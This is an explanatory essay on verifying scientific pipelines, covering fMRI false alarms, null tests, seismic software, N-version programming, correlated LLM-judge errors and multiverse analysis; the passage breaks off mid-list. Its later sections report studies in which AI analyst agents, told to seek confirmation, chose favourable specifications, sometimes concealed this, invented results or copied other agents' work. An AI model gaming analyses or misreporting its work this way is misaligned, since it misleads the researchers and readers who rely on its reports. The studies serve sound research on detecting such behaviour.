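The packages' standard methods base the last step on a mathematical model of the noise, whereas a permutation test uses the scans themselves. To compare ten patients with ten healthy people, the software shuffles the labels "patient" and "healthy" at random, repeats the analysis and records the largest cluster. It does this thousands of times to find how large the largest cluster tends to be when the labels mean nothing. A cluster in the real comparison is significant if it is larger than 95% of the recorded clusters.

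A single group has no labels to shuffle, so the software instead reverses the sign of the results for randomly chosen people, turning increases into decreases. This version assumes that chance errors are equally likely in both directions.

### What the null tests found

The standard methods kept to the promised 5% for single voxels but not for clusters:

| Method | Null analyses with a false alarm |
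|---|---|
| Single voxels | 5% or less |
| Clusters, threshold 0.001 | Usually somewhat above 5% |
| Clusters, threshold 0.01, SPM | 13–20% |
| Clusters, threshold 0.01, FSL | 14–18% |
| Clusters, threshold 0.01, AFNI | 23–31% |
| Permutation test, two groups | About 5% |
| Permutation test, one group | Sometimes above 5% |

The three ranges for the 0.01 threshold come from one typical setting, a comparison of two groups of ten people from Beijing. The highest rate in the whole study was 70%, for FSL with single groups of 40 people from Oulu. The researchers had quoted this figure to show how bad the problem could be, but in *Reply to Cox et al. and Kessler et al.* (2017) they agreed that it gave too pessimistic a picture.

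The main cause was that the packages' noise model had the wrong shape. Neighbouring voxels tend to rise and fall together, and the model had this correlation fading with distance along a bell-shaped curve. In real scans it fades more slowly, so chance produces larger clusters than the model predicts, and the software set its minimum cluster size too low. The error was worse at the 0.01 threshold because more voxels pass it and form larger clusters, whose size depends on the correlation between distant voxels, which the model underestimates.

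The packages also wrongly assumed that the noise was equally smooth throughout the brain. An earlier version of the study, *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (2015), found that false clusters appeared most often in the posterior cingulate, a region towards the back of the brain, and least often in white matter.

While investigating AFNI's high false-alarm rates, Eklund and colleagues found a bug in the program that calculates its size limit. Fixing it lowered the rate in one setting from 31.0% to 27.1% at the 0.01 threshold, and from 11.5% to 8.6% at 0.001. At the 0.01 threshold, the bug accounted for only about 4 of the 26 percentage points above the intended rate, though several news outlets concentrated on it. Verification could have caught the bug, but not the larger problem that the specification described the noise wrongly.

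### Replies and further tests

Guillaume Flandin and Karl Friston, who work at the London centre that develops SPM, argue in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* (2017) that the results largely support the standard methods. The formulas for cluster size are approximations that hold only at strict thresholds, so theory already predicted that they would fail at looser ones. Flandin and Friston repeated the two-group comparison in SPM with a threshold of 0.001 and found acceptable error rates.

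This is a good defence of SPM at its default threshold of 0.001. But FSL's default was 0.01, so its users could get the faulty method without choosing it. Flandin and Friston had also used voxels of about 3 mm, whereas the original study used 2 mm. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017), in a commentary on *Cluster failure*, point out that the standard method's results depend heavily on voxel size. A null test of one group of settings therefore does not show that the method is safe with others.

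Flandin and Friston also doubted that the scans were null data in the single-group tests. Everyone in a group had the same imaginary timetable. If all the scans drifted in a similar way, for instance while the scanner's magnetic signal settled, the drift might match the timetable. The software would then correctly report a pattern common to the group. As evidence, they noted that even the permutation test gave too many alarms for single groups.

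Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols tested this explanation in *Cluster failure revisited* (2018) by giving each person a different random timetable. The false-alarm rates did not fall, but the researchers found that many people's scans, especially those from Oulu, shared patterns. Signals near a large vein at the top of the head often matched the imaginary tasks by chance. Comparing two groups cancels out such patterns, but testing one group does not.

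The researchers then used software to remove these patterns and counted both increases and decreases as responses. The permutation test's error rate for single groups fell to about 5% for Beijing and Cambridge, and also for Oulu after they retrained the software on Oulu scans. The error rate of FSL's standard method stayed above 5% after the same cleaning. Flandin and Friston were therefore right that the null data contained something real, but that does not fully explain why the standard method failed.

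AFNI's developers, Cox, Chen and colleagues (2017), also replied, in *FMRI Clustering in AFNI*, that critics had greatly overstated the bug's effect and that AFNI was not particularly worse than the other packages. Eklund and colleagues agreed that the bug mattered little and that AFNI did not have the highest false-alarm rate in every setting. The developers also replaced the bell-shaped curve with one that fades more slowly, which greatly reduced the false alarms, though some rates stayed above 5%. AFNI's training slides recommend the new model only for thresholds of 0.002 or stricter. AFNI now also offers permutation tests.

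### How many studies were affected

The original article seemed to imply that its findings cast doubt on 40,000 fMRI studies, roughly the whole literature. Nichols soon regretted the number, and the researchers asked the journal to correct it. The journal declined at first, on the grounds that the change was to an interpretation and not a fact, but later published the correction.

In *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), on the NISOx blog, Nichols made a rough estimate from surveys of published papers. About 80% of the 40,000 papers contained original data, 59% of those corrected for multiple tests, 79% of those used clusters, and 24% of those used a threshold of 0.01 or looser:

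40,000 × 0.80 × 0.59 × 0.79 × 0.24 ≈ 3,600.

Another 13,000 papers had made no correction, so the problem the salmon illustrated was probably more common than the one the null tests found. In a new estimate in 2018, Eklund and colleagues put the number of fMRI studies that had used the standard method with the 0.01 threshold at about 2,500 of 23,000.

These studies may still be right. A very strong effect would probably remain significant under a better method, while one that barely passed the 5% threshold might not. Reanalysing the original scans is the surest way to check, but most researchers had not shared theirs.

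### Making null data by shuffling

Researchers often have no null data, meaning data known to contain no effect, but they can make some by shuffling labels. *Controlling the familywise error rate in widefield optical neuroimaging of functional connectivity* did this with brain scans of 26 mice. It randomly chose 10,000 of the 10,400,600 ways to divide the mice into two groups of 13 and compared the two groups each time. The groups differed only by chance, so the share of comparisons that found a difference was the false-alarm rate. For tools that examine the inside of AI models, untrained networks can serve as null data.

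Shuffling must preserve any structure in the data that is unrelated to the effect. If doctors measure each patient before and after a treatment, researchers should swap measurements only within each patient, because two measurements of the same person resemble each other. Measurements taken one after another are harder to shuffle, since each tends to resemble the last. Flandin and Friston give this as one reason to prefer formulas to permutation tests.

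Shuffling can also hide a source of false alarms. Suppose a hospital scanned all its patients on one machine and all its healthy volunteers on another. The pipeline might report a difference between the machines as a difference between the groups. Shuffling the labels would put scans from both machines in each group, so the null test could give a false alarm rate of exactly 5% even though the original comparison was misleading.

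### Shifting one detector against another

Physicists cannot shield a detector from gravitational waves to record pure noise, so they shift one detector's recording in time against another's. A wave travels at the speed of light and takes at most about 10 milliseconds to get from one LIGO site to the other. After a 5-second shift, a single wave can no longer appear in both recordings at the same moment. Any match between the shifted recordings is a coincidence, and each new shift provides another stretch of null data.

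*Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* describes how researchers used this method to estimate the false-alarm rate for the signal of September 2010, which later turned out to be planted. They began with 100 shifts, none of which produced a match as strong as the candidate. With so few shifts, they could show only that noise would produce such a match less than once in 23 years. They then took four months of data and tried every possible shift in steps of 5 seconds, which gave the equivalent of about 200,000 years of null data. Five matches in that data were at least as strong as the candidate, a rate of about one in 40,000 years.

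The search had six categories, three mass ranges for each of two detector combinations, and a false alarm could have appeared in any of them. Dividing 40,000 by six gives about 7,000, so the published rate is one in 7,000 years. The search covered about half a year of usable data, so the chance of such a false alarm during it was about 0.007%.

All five strong matches paired the candidate's own signal in Washington State with noise in Louisiana. When the physicists left out the 8 seconds around the candidate, no match was as strong. Leaving those seconds out would have been correct if the candidate was a real wave, but if it was noise, it belonged in the estimate, and removing it would have understated the noise. They did not yet know which it was, and the published figure, which includes the candidate, is the more cautious one.

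Time shifts measure only how often unrelated disturbances coincide. An electrical storm that disturbed both detectors at once could imitate a wave, but shifting the recordings would separate its two traces, so the null data would not include that coincidence. The physicists therefore also had to check the other instruments at each site for a common cause.

### Null data need realistic noise

A null test gives the right false-alarm rate only if the noise in the null data resembles the noise in the data researchers want to analyse. Before the 2016 study, developers had tested fMRI methods mainly on simulated scans, because real ones were expensive. If a simulation is built on the same bell-shaped curve that the software assumes, the software can pass the test and still fail on real scans.

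Real scans can also be unsuitable as null data. The psychologist Scott Slotnick argued that resting scans are not null because the resting brain has its own patterns of activity. Nichols, Eklund and Knutsson answered in *A defense of using resting state fMRI as null data* (2017). They added in their 2018 paper that the resemblance between distant voxels also fades slowly in scans of phantoms, test objects with no brain activity. Resting brain activity therefore cannot be the only reason that the bell-shaped curve doesn't fit.

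In one case, resting scans made a method look safer than it was. FSL's FLAME1 method, which estimates how much people differ in their response to a task, often had a false-alarm rate below 5% on these scans. But people in resting scans do no task, so the true difference in their responses is zero. FLAME1 cannot estimate a value below zero, so any error overstates the difference and makes the method too conservative. When Eklund and colleagues compared groups of people who had all done the same task, FLAME1 raised as many false alarms as FSL's standard method.

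## If independent pipelines agree, is the answer right?

Known-answer tests and null tests measure how one pipeline performs on specially chosen data. Researchers can also check a result on the real data by obtaining it a second time. The strength of this check depends on how much the two attempts have in common.

A reproduction reruns the same code on the same data, so it can expose random errors but not faults in the code. It also shows whether the code produces the published number, which readers cannot take for granted. In *Learning from reproducing computational results*, Krafczyk, Shi and colleagues (2021) obtained code and data for 55 of 306 articles in a computational physics journal. They spent up to four hours on each of the 55, partly reproduced the results of 18, and fully reproduced none.

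To find faults in the code itself, researchers need a second program that somebody else wrote.

### Nine seismic packages

Oil companies look for oil and gas under the sea by sending sound into the seabed and recording the echoes. The recordings are very noisy, so software puts them through about 30 mathematical steps before a geologist sees a picture of the rock layers. In the early 1990s, competing companies each had their own software, written in secret but largely from the same published algorithms. Les Hatton and Andy Roberts saw that these separately written programs provided a ready-made experiment. Hatton (1997) calls it T2 in *The T-Experiments*. T1 was a companion study that searched source code for faults without running it.

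The experiment compared nine packages, each with about 750,000 lines of code. A 46-page document fixed the order of the steps and every setting a user could choose, and the experimenters checked that the companies had followed it. All the data went through 14 published algorithms in sequence, and the experimenters compared the packages' outputs after each one. They tested another 20 steps, which involved the companies' own methods, on side branches with part of the data. They also wrote their comparison software twice, to avoid mistaking their own bugs for the companies'.

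The first step only read the data from tape and converted the number format. The packages then agreed to within about 0.001%, apart from subtle errors in two of them. By the fourth comparison, the spread between packages was about 8%. Between the sixth and the tenth, where the steps involved heavy computation, it jumped to between 30% and 100%. A step that compressed the data reduced it to about 20%, but it had returned to about 100% when the data reached the geologist. Hatton sums this up as a fall from six significant figures of agreement to one.

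Geologists need about three significant figures to place a well. Hatton showed the nine pictures to experienced geologists from other companies, who confirmed that the differences could change their conclusions about where the gas or oil lay. A company could have drilled a $20 million well in the wrong place.

Hatton considered other causes before blaming software faults. Differences between the computers could not explain the disagreement, because a single package run on different machines in an earlier test had agreed to four figures. Vague instructions were part of the problem on the side branches, where the spread was two to seven times worse, but the 14 main algorithms were published mathematics. The most direct evidence is that several times the experimenters told developers about a discrepancy, and each time the developers found a fault in their code and removed the discrepancy by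 correcting it. Some of these faults had gone unnoticed for years. The experimenters did this for only some of the discrepancies, however, so faults may not account for all of them.

In *Defects, Scientific Computation and the Scientific Method*, Hatton writes that every correction brought the packages closer together, but that nobody could say what they were converging on. The rock was out of reach, and drilling would have disturbed it, so nobody could check the results against it. The comparison also could not reveal a mistake that all nine packages shared, because their results would have agreed.

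Comparing the outputs after each step helped show where the packages diverged. Marine scientists later did the same with programs that map the seafloor from sonar echoes. *How Reliable is Scientific Software?* (Wilson, 2021) reports that the outputs of these programs already differed widely after the first two processing stages, partly because the developers had made different scientific assumptions.

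### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Some engineers hoped this would make software safer. If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities to write a program for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight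 and Leveson used a different set for each program, because using the same tests might have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). This happened 1,255 times, and eight programs failed together on each of two inputs.

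About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give a different answer when the computer rounds the numbers. More than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. Programs from both universities shared faults, so separating the students did not stop them from making the same mistakes.

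Voting still reduced failures, but by much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports an average of about 700 failures per million inputs for single programs and 40 for groups of three, which is about a 17-fold improvement. With independent failures, the groups would have averaged about one failure per million, an improvement of several hundred times.

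The computer scientist Algirdas Avizienis and several of his former students disputed the experiment. They said that its student programmers had worked too casually and tested too little, and that a more disciplined project at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had found hardly any identical faults. Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The newer UCLA project had counted only identical faults, but different faults can also make programs fail on the same input, and these shared failures are what matter. The best answer to the critics came from a NASA project in which 20 programs were developed by a method close to the one they recommended, and the failures were still not independent.

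Mark Joseph, a critic of Knight and Leveson, argued that voting gives a wrong answer only when most of the versions make similar errors. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed. Joseph's objection matters more for scientists than for missile defence, because when two pipelines go wrong in different ways, their disagreement warns the scientist that something is wrong.

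AI coding agents have made the experiment easy to repeat. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to five agent systems running 23 models and asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

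The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which is sometimes smaller. Several agents made this mistake, and it appeared in all three languages. Taking a majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and the worst case from 10,469 to 419. The vote removed mistakes that only one of the three programs had made, so mistakes shared by two remained.

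### The effective number of checks

A simple formula shows how much shared errors reduce the value of extra pipelines. Suppose *n* pipelines estimate the same quantities, and their errors all have the same variance *σ*². Let *ρ* be the correlation between the errors of any two pipelines, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. The variance of the average error is then

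(*σ*² / *n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

With unrelated errors it would be *σ*² / *n*. The effective number of checks is the number of pipelines with unrelated errors that would give the same variance:

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

Nine pipelines with a correlation of *ρ* = 0.5 have an effective number of 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8. Adding more pipelines hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*ρ*, which is 2 here.

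| Correlation between errors | Effective number, 3 pipelines | Effective number, 9 pipelines | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Researchers can measure the correlation only on cases with known answers, because they need those answers to calculate the errors. The formula also misses constant errors that all the pipelines share. If every pipeline reports every temperature two degrees too high, the correlation is unaffected because the error is the same in every case.

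### What agreement and disagreement prove

If two pipelines are supposed to calculate exactly the same thing and their answers differ by more than rounding error, at least one is wrong. If their builders made different but defensible choices, the answers may differ even though neither pipeline has a mistake. Either way, the disagreement does not show which answer to believe, and trusting the majority is risky when several pipelines may share a fault.

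How much agreement tells you depends on how correlated the pipelines' errors are. Suppose two pipelines answer a yes-or-no question and each is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 81% of cases and both are wrong in 1%, so an answer they agree on is right 98.8% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are right in 85.5% of cases and both are wrong in 5.5%, so an answer they agree on is right 94% of the time. With a correlation of 1, it is right 90% of the time, which is no better than one pipeline alone.

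In this example, the correlated pipelines agree in 91% of cases and the independent ones in 82%. A high rate of agreement can therefore mean that the pipelines are accurate or that they make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson point out that researchers in two earlier experiments had assumed two programs were right whenever they agreed, so they could not have noticed an error that both made.

Agreement on a long number is stronger evidence than agreement on yes or no, because two unrelated bugs are very unlikely to produce the same six digits. A match does not rule out a mistake in the specification, a faulty library that both programs use, or an error in the data.

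### Errors that language models share

Researchers who use an LLM to grade or analyse data often ask a second LLM to check the first. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied how often this would fail, using the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On another set, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. More accurate models made more similar errors.

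Part of the reason may be that some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, accounted for this by measuring how strongly each question drew other models to the same wrong answer. Pairs of the 38 models still made the same mistakes more often than this would predict, but the excess was modest, about 0.14 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (the maximum). For anyone who relies on two models agreeing, shared errors caused by a tempting wrong answer are as dangerous as those with any other cause.

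Shared errors also distort grades. If an LLM judge would give the same wrong answer as the model it is grading, it marks that answer correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. The judges underrated more accurate models because they marked correct answers wrong on questions they had gotten wrong themselves.

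Some researchers have a panel of LLM judges vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and an answer counted as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On three other tasks, the best member beat the panel.

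Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so some of these errors were on pairs that people also disagreed about. But ambiguity does not explain the whole result, because the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones on pairs where at least 80% of people had given the same answer. People also tend to disagree with the majority on the same pairs as each other, but less than the models do. Kohli estimated that ten human labels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the task.

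Larger panels have the same problem. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 models were worth about two independent votes on similar tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often went to a wrong answer that many models shared.

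Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap even more. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses in 400 cases. Each was right between 91% and 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. This estimate is uncertain because the models made so few errors, and the true figure could plausibly be from 1.3 to 1.6.

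Ignoring the overlap can lead researchers to report differences that the evidence does not support. Hossain and colleagues had ten smaller judges compare two sets of responses, and drew many samples of 100 cases. In up to 28% of samples, one set looked significantly better when they counted each of a sample's 1,000 votes as separate evidence, but not when they counted each case once.

### Do models from different developers make different mistakes?

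Choosing models from different companies helps only a little. Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company shared wrong answers only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs from different companies. Kohli found an average correlation of about 0.44 for models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different ones. The three most similar pairs all came from different companies, and the most similar was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the correlation was 0.42 across companies and 0.40 among three versions of Google's Gemini, so using models from different companies gave no advantage.

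Hossain and colleagues found a much larger difference between strong and weak models. The errors of the leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small models that anyone can download. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a majority vote of just GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3%. A weak judge may be independent mainly because it makes many mistakes of its own, and these can lower the vote's accuracy more than its independence raises it.

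Choosing judges carefully can make a panel both more independent and more accurate. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them with less accurate models that made different errors. This raised their measure of the panel's effective size by 25% to 56% and the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, depending on the task. They needed human labels to choose the replacements. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted answers to identify which errors the judges share before relying on their votes.

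Tieman and Markou tried to predict shared errors without knowing any correct answers. They measured how much smaller two models' responses to open-ended questions became when compressed together instead of separately. A large reduction means the models write in similar patterns. The pairs that differed most by this measure had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the pairs that differed least. The measure can help in choosing which models to combine, but the relationship across all pairs was weak, so the measure cannot show that a particular pair is independent.

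## How much does a result depend on choices that readers never see?

A fork is a point in an analysis where two or more choices are defensible, so sound pipelines can differ. A specification is one complete set of choices, from raw data to final estimate. A published paper usually reports one specification or a few similar ones, and readers rarely learn what results the others would have produced.

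Suppose researchers want to know whether an after-school tutoring programme raises test scores. They compare pupils whose school offered tutoring with pupils whose school did not, and they have three choices to make. They can count every pupil who was offered tutoring, or only those who came to at least half the sessions. They can compare the scores as they stand, or adjust for each pupil's score the year before. They can use the maths score, or the average of maths and reading. Two options for each of three choices give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 specifications. The table shows invented estimates of the gain, in points, for each specification. Gains above 2.5 points are statistically significant.

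| Tutored pupils counted | Adjusted for last year's score | Maths | Maths and reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | No | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| All | Yes | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Only regular attenders | No | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Only regular attenders | Yes | 2.6 | 1.7 |

A multiverse analysis runs every defensible combination of choices and reports all the results. A specification curve plots those results in order of size, with marks underneath to show which choices produced each one. Here the curve would run from 0.5 to 4.1 points. Three of the eight results are significant, and the marks would show that all three come from analyses that count only regular attenders. Each extra fork with two options doubles the number of specifications, so 10 forks give 1,024 and 20 give more than a million. Researchers with many forks therefore have to run only some of the specifications.

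The researchers also have to decide which specifications are defensible. Pupils who keep coming to after-school sessions are probably keener than the average pupil in the comparison group, and might have scored higher even without tutoring. If they reject those four specifications, the range shrinks to between 0.5 and 2.0 points and no result is significant.

Even a researcher who runs only one test can get a misleading *p*-value. The usual *p*-value assumes that the choice of test did not depend on the data, but a researcher may choose a test after looking at the data and would have chosen another if the data had looked different. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this problem the garden of forking paths.

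### Seventy teams and one set of brain scans

*Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues, 2020) measured how much such choices matter in brain imaging. Seventy teams received the same fMRI scans of 108 people making decisions about risky gains and losses. Each team had up to 100 days to analyse the scans as it normally would and answer yes or no to nine hypotheses, each of which predicted activity in a particular brain region.

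No two teams used the same workflow. On one hypothesis, 84% of teams answered yes, and on three others only about 6% did. On the remaining five, between 21% and 37% answered yes. On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, compared with 50% for an even split. Other researchers in the field bet money on the outcome, and their bets implied that on average 69% of teams would answer yes to a hypothesis, but fewer than a third did.

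Each team also submitted maps of how strongly each part of the brain seemed to respond, before applying any cut-off for significance. For every hypothesis, a large group of teams had similar maps, with average correlations between 0.44 and 0.85, but teams within that group gave different answers. The answers still varied about as much when the organisers applied one cut-off and one definition of each brain region to all the maps, so different cut-offs were not the main reason. Small differences between maps can put a weak response just above or just below the same cut-off.

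The organisers then pooled the maps, taking into account that they all came from the same scans. The pooled maps supported four of the hypotheses, including three on which most teams had answered no. A majority vote would have missed these three effects, because a yes-or-no answer discards the weak evidence that many teams' maps shared.

Some of the disagreement came from mistakes. On two hypotheses, seven teams had maps that were nearly the reverse of everyone else's. Four of these teams used models that did not separate the brain's response to larger gains from its response to doing the task at all.

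Disagreement of this kind is common outside brain imaging too. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) covers 100 published studies. For each study, at least five analysts independently reanalysed the data behind one claim. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result as the original study, within a set tolerance.

### What 150 AI agents disagreed about

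One finance study with many human teams took about 27 years of working time. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, repeated its design with 150 AI agents in about 25 hours, for $1,558. The agents ran on two Claude models and analysed ten years of trades and price quotes for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. Each agent estimated how fast six properties of the market, such as trading volume and volatility, had changed. Gao and Xiao had to isolate the agents from one another because in trial runs some had found and copied other agents' work.

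The agents disagreed most about trading volume. Those that counted dollars found that it had risen by about 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found it had fallen by about 4.6% a year. This choice of measure accounted for 95% of the variance between agents. Both answers are correct, because share prices rose, so people traded fewer shares but a higher total dollar value. No single choice mattered as much on the other questions. For market efficiency, which concerns how unpredictable price movements are, the most important choice accounted for 17% of the variance.

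The spread between analysts therefore does not measure their error rate. The spread on trading volume was wide even though both groups had calculated correctly, and it would have been zero if all 150 agents had made the same mistake.

The fraction of analyses that support a claim depends on which analysts take part, so it is not the probability that the claim is true. Of the 150 Claude agents, 60 counted shares. When Gao and Xiao gave the same task to 35 agents running OpenAI's Codex software, 34 counted shares. The interquartile range of the estimates (the width of their middle half) was 10.7 percentage points for Claude and 1.7 for Codex. Anyone using only Codex would have concluded that the answer hardly depended on who did the analysis.

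Models that tend to make the same choices can make a result look more robust than it is, much as correlated errors make a panel of judges look more reliable than it is. All 150 agents estimated change over time by fitting a trend line, though the wording of their instructions may have encouraged this. In the human study, 58% of teams used relative changes instead, which no agent tried. The agents' choices also varied by model. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6 used one family of measures, while every agent on Claude Opus 4.6 used another.

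Gao and Xiao then tested whether criticism would bring the agents' estimates closer together. Two AI reviewers rated each report and described its weaknesses, and the agents revised their work. Although 42% of the agents changed a measure, the interquartile range of the estimates changed by less than 11% on every question. Across the six questions, 28% of the estimates moved towards the median and 36% moved away from it.

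Next, each agent read the five reports with the highest ratings and revised its work again. Among agents that settled on the same kind of measure, the spread fell by 80% to 99%. But the agents seem to have imitated the reports. For trading volume, 87% of the agents that had measured it in dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had measured it in shares switched to dollars, and they gave no analytical reason for the change. Agreement among agents that have read each other's work is therefore weak evidence that they have found the best method.

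### Steering an AI analyst

The wording of a request can also change the result. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses with four models on three datasets. The analyses tested whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players, whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and whether people who watch more television news show a stronger link between their ideology and policy views. The instructions specified the quantity to estimate, so the agents could not disagree by measuring different things, as they had with trading volume.

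Bertran and colleagues wrote five versions of the instructions, which they call personas:

- **Neutral:** analyse the data rigorously.
- **Negative:** the hypothesis is probably false.
- **Positive:** the hypothesis is probably true.
- **Confirmation-seeking:** search for the specification that most favours the hypothesis and is still defensible.
- **Strongly confirmation-seeking:** do the same at any cost, and keep quiet about it in the report.

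Agents with the strongly confirmation-seeking persona supported the hypothesis more often than agents with the negative persona, by 34 percentage points on the television data and 66 on the programming data. Most of this difference came from the instruction to search for confirmation, since the positive and negative personas differed only modestly. These figures measure how much agents' conclusions shift when someone asks for a particular answer, not how much agents disagree without such a request. Even among analyses that passed an audit, though, estimates on the television data ranged from negative to positive.

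The auditor, the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the complete record of each run, including the code. It passed 67% of the runs and rejected those with faults such as invented results or a wrong quantity. It rejected between 21% and 23% of runs with the three milder personas, and more than half of the runs with orders to search. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap between personas but did not close it, so some searches had produced analyses that the auditor accepted. The auditor passed 82% of Sonnet's own runs and 52% of those by the weakest performer, Qwen3 Coder. Sonnet may have done better work, but it may also have overlooked mistakes that it tends to make itself.

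In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), the agents received a belief but no instruction to search. On each of four questions, such as whether immigration affects public support for the welfare state, 20 agents held one view and 20 held an opposing one. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds, looked at the results as it went, and chose one model to report.

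In the first round, the two sides had nearly identical results. Their results diverged over the next nine rounds, and diverged further when they chose what to report. For example, two agents found much the same link between more immigration and less support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent treated the link as evidence, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to other differences between countries and adjusted for them. On this question, the final gap between the two sides was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views who had analysed the same data.

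Miao and colleagues also ran a null test, shuffling the data to break any link between immigration and attitudes. The two sides still reported opposite effects, with a gap 40% as large as on the real data. Because the shuffled data contained no real effect, this gap could come only from the agents' choices. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues propose a related check in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*. They make reasonable changes to the data and test whether an agent can reliably tell signal from noise.

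Reviewers seldom objected to the reported analyses. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the 160 reports, and it passed both sides about equally often. Three people with doctoral-level training in statistics each judged the same 40 of these reports, and 78% of the 40 won approval from at least two of them. All the reviewers saw only a summary of the final analysis, about as detailed as a journal article, so they could not judge how the agent had picked it from 100 candidates.

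Each agent's work took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. A company that wanted a favourable result could commission 100 such analyses for $168 and publish the one it liked best. A reader who checked that analysis line by line might find nothing wrong with it. People could always report selectively, but trying many specifications used to take time and skill. The agents' software can also log every specification they try, which can make selective reporting easier to detect, but only if readers can see the logs.

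Telling an agent what it believes does not always change its estimates. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, tested the same immigration question with newer AI models, running 20 analyses each with Claude Code and Codex. Telling the agents that they believed immigration reduces support for social policies left their average estimates almost unchanged. This result may differ from that of Miao and colleagues partly because Alizadeh and colleagues averaged the estimates from all the statistical models that an agent ran, while Miao and colleagues used the one result that each agent had selected after seeing the rest.

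When Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, Claude Code's estimates still changed little, but it declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 2 of 20 under neutral instructions. Codex's count rose only from 3 to 5. Twelve of Claude Code's 20 plans had no rule for what would count as support, and at least ten of those twelve runs ended by supporting the hypothesis. A check that compared only the estimates would have missed the change in conclusions. Researchers can guard against such a change by fixing the rule before the analysis and having a script apply it.

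### Listing the forks before running anything

Gao and Xiao concluded from their 150 agents that a large population mostly rediscovers the same few forks. They therefore designed a method, agentic multiverse analysis, in which one agent lists the forks directly and other agents check its work. It starts from the data and code of a published paper:

1. An agent reproduces the paper's main estimate. The analysis stops if it cannot.
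2. Another agent lists the forks and their options, each based on something in the paper's files. It found between 138 and 266 options per paper.
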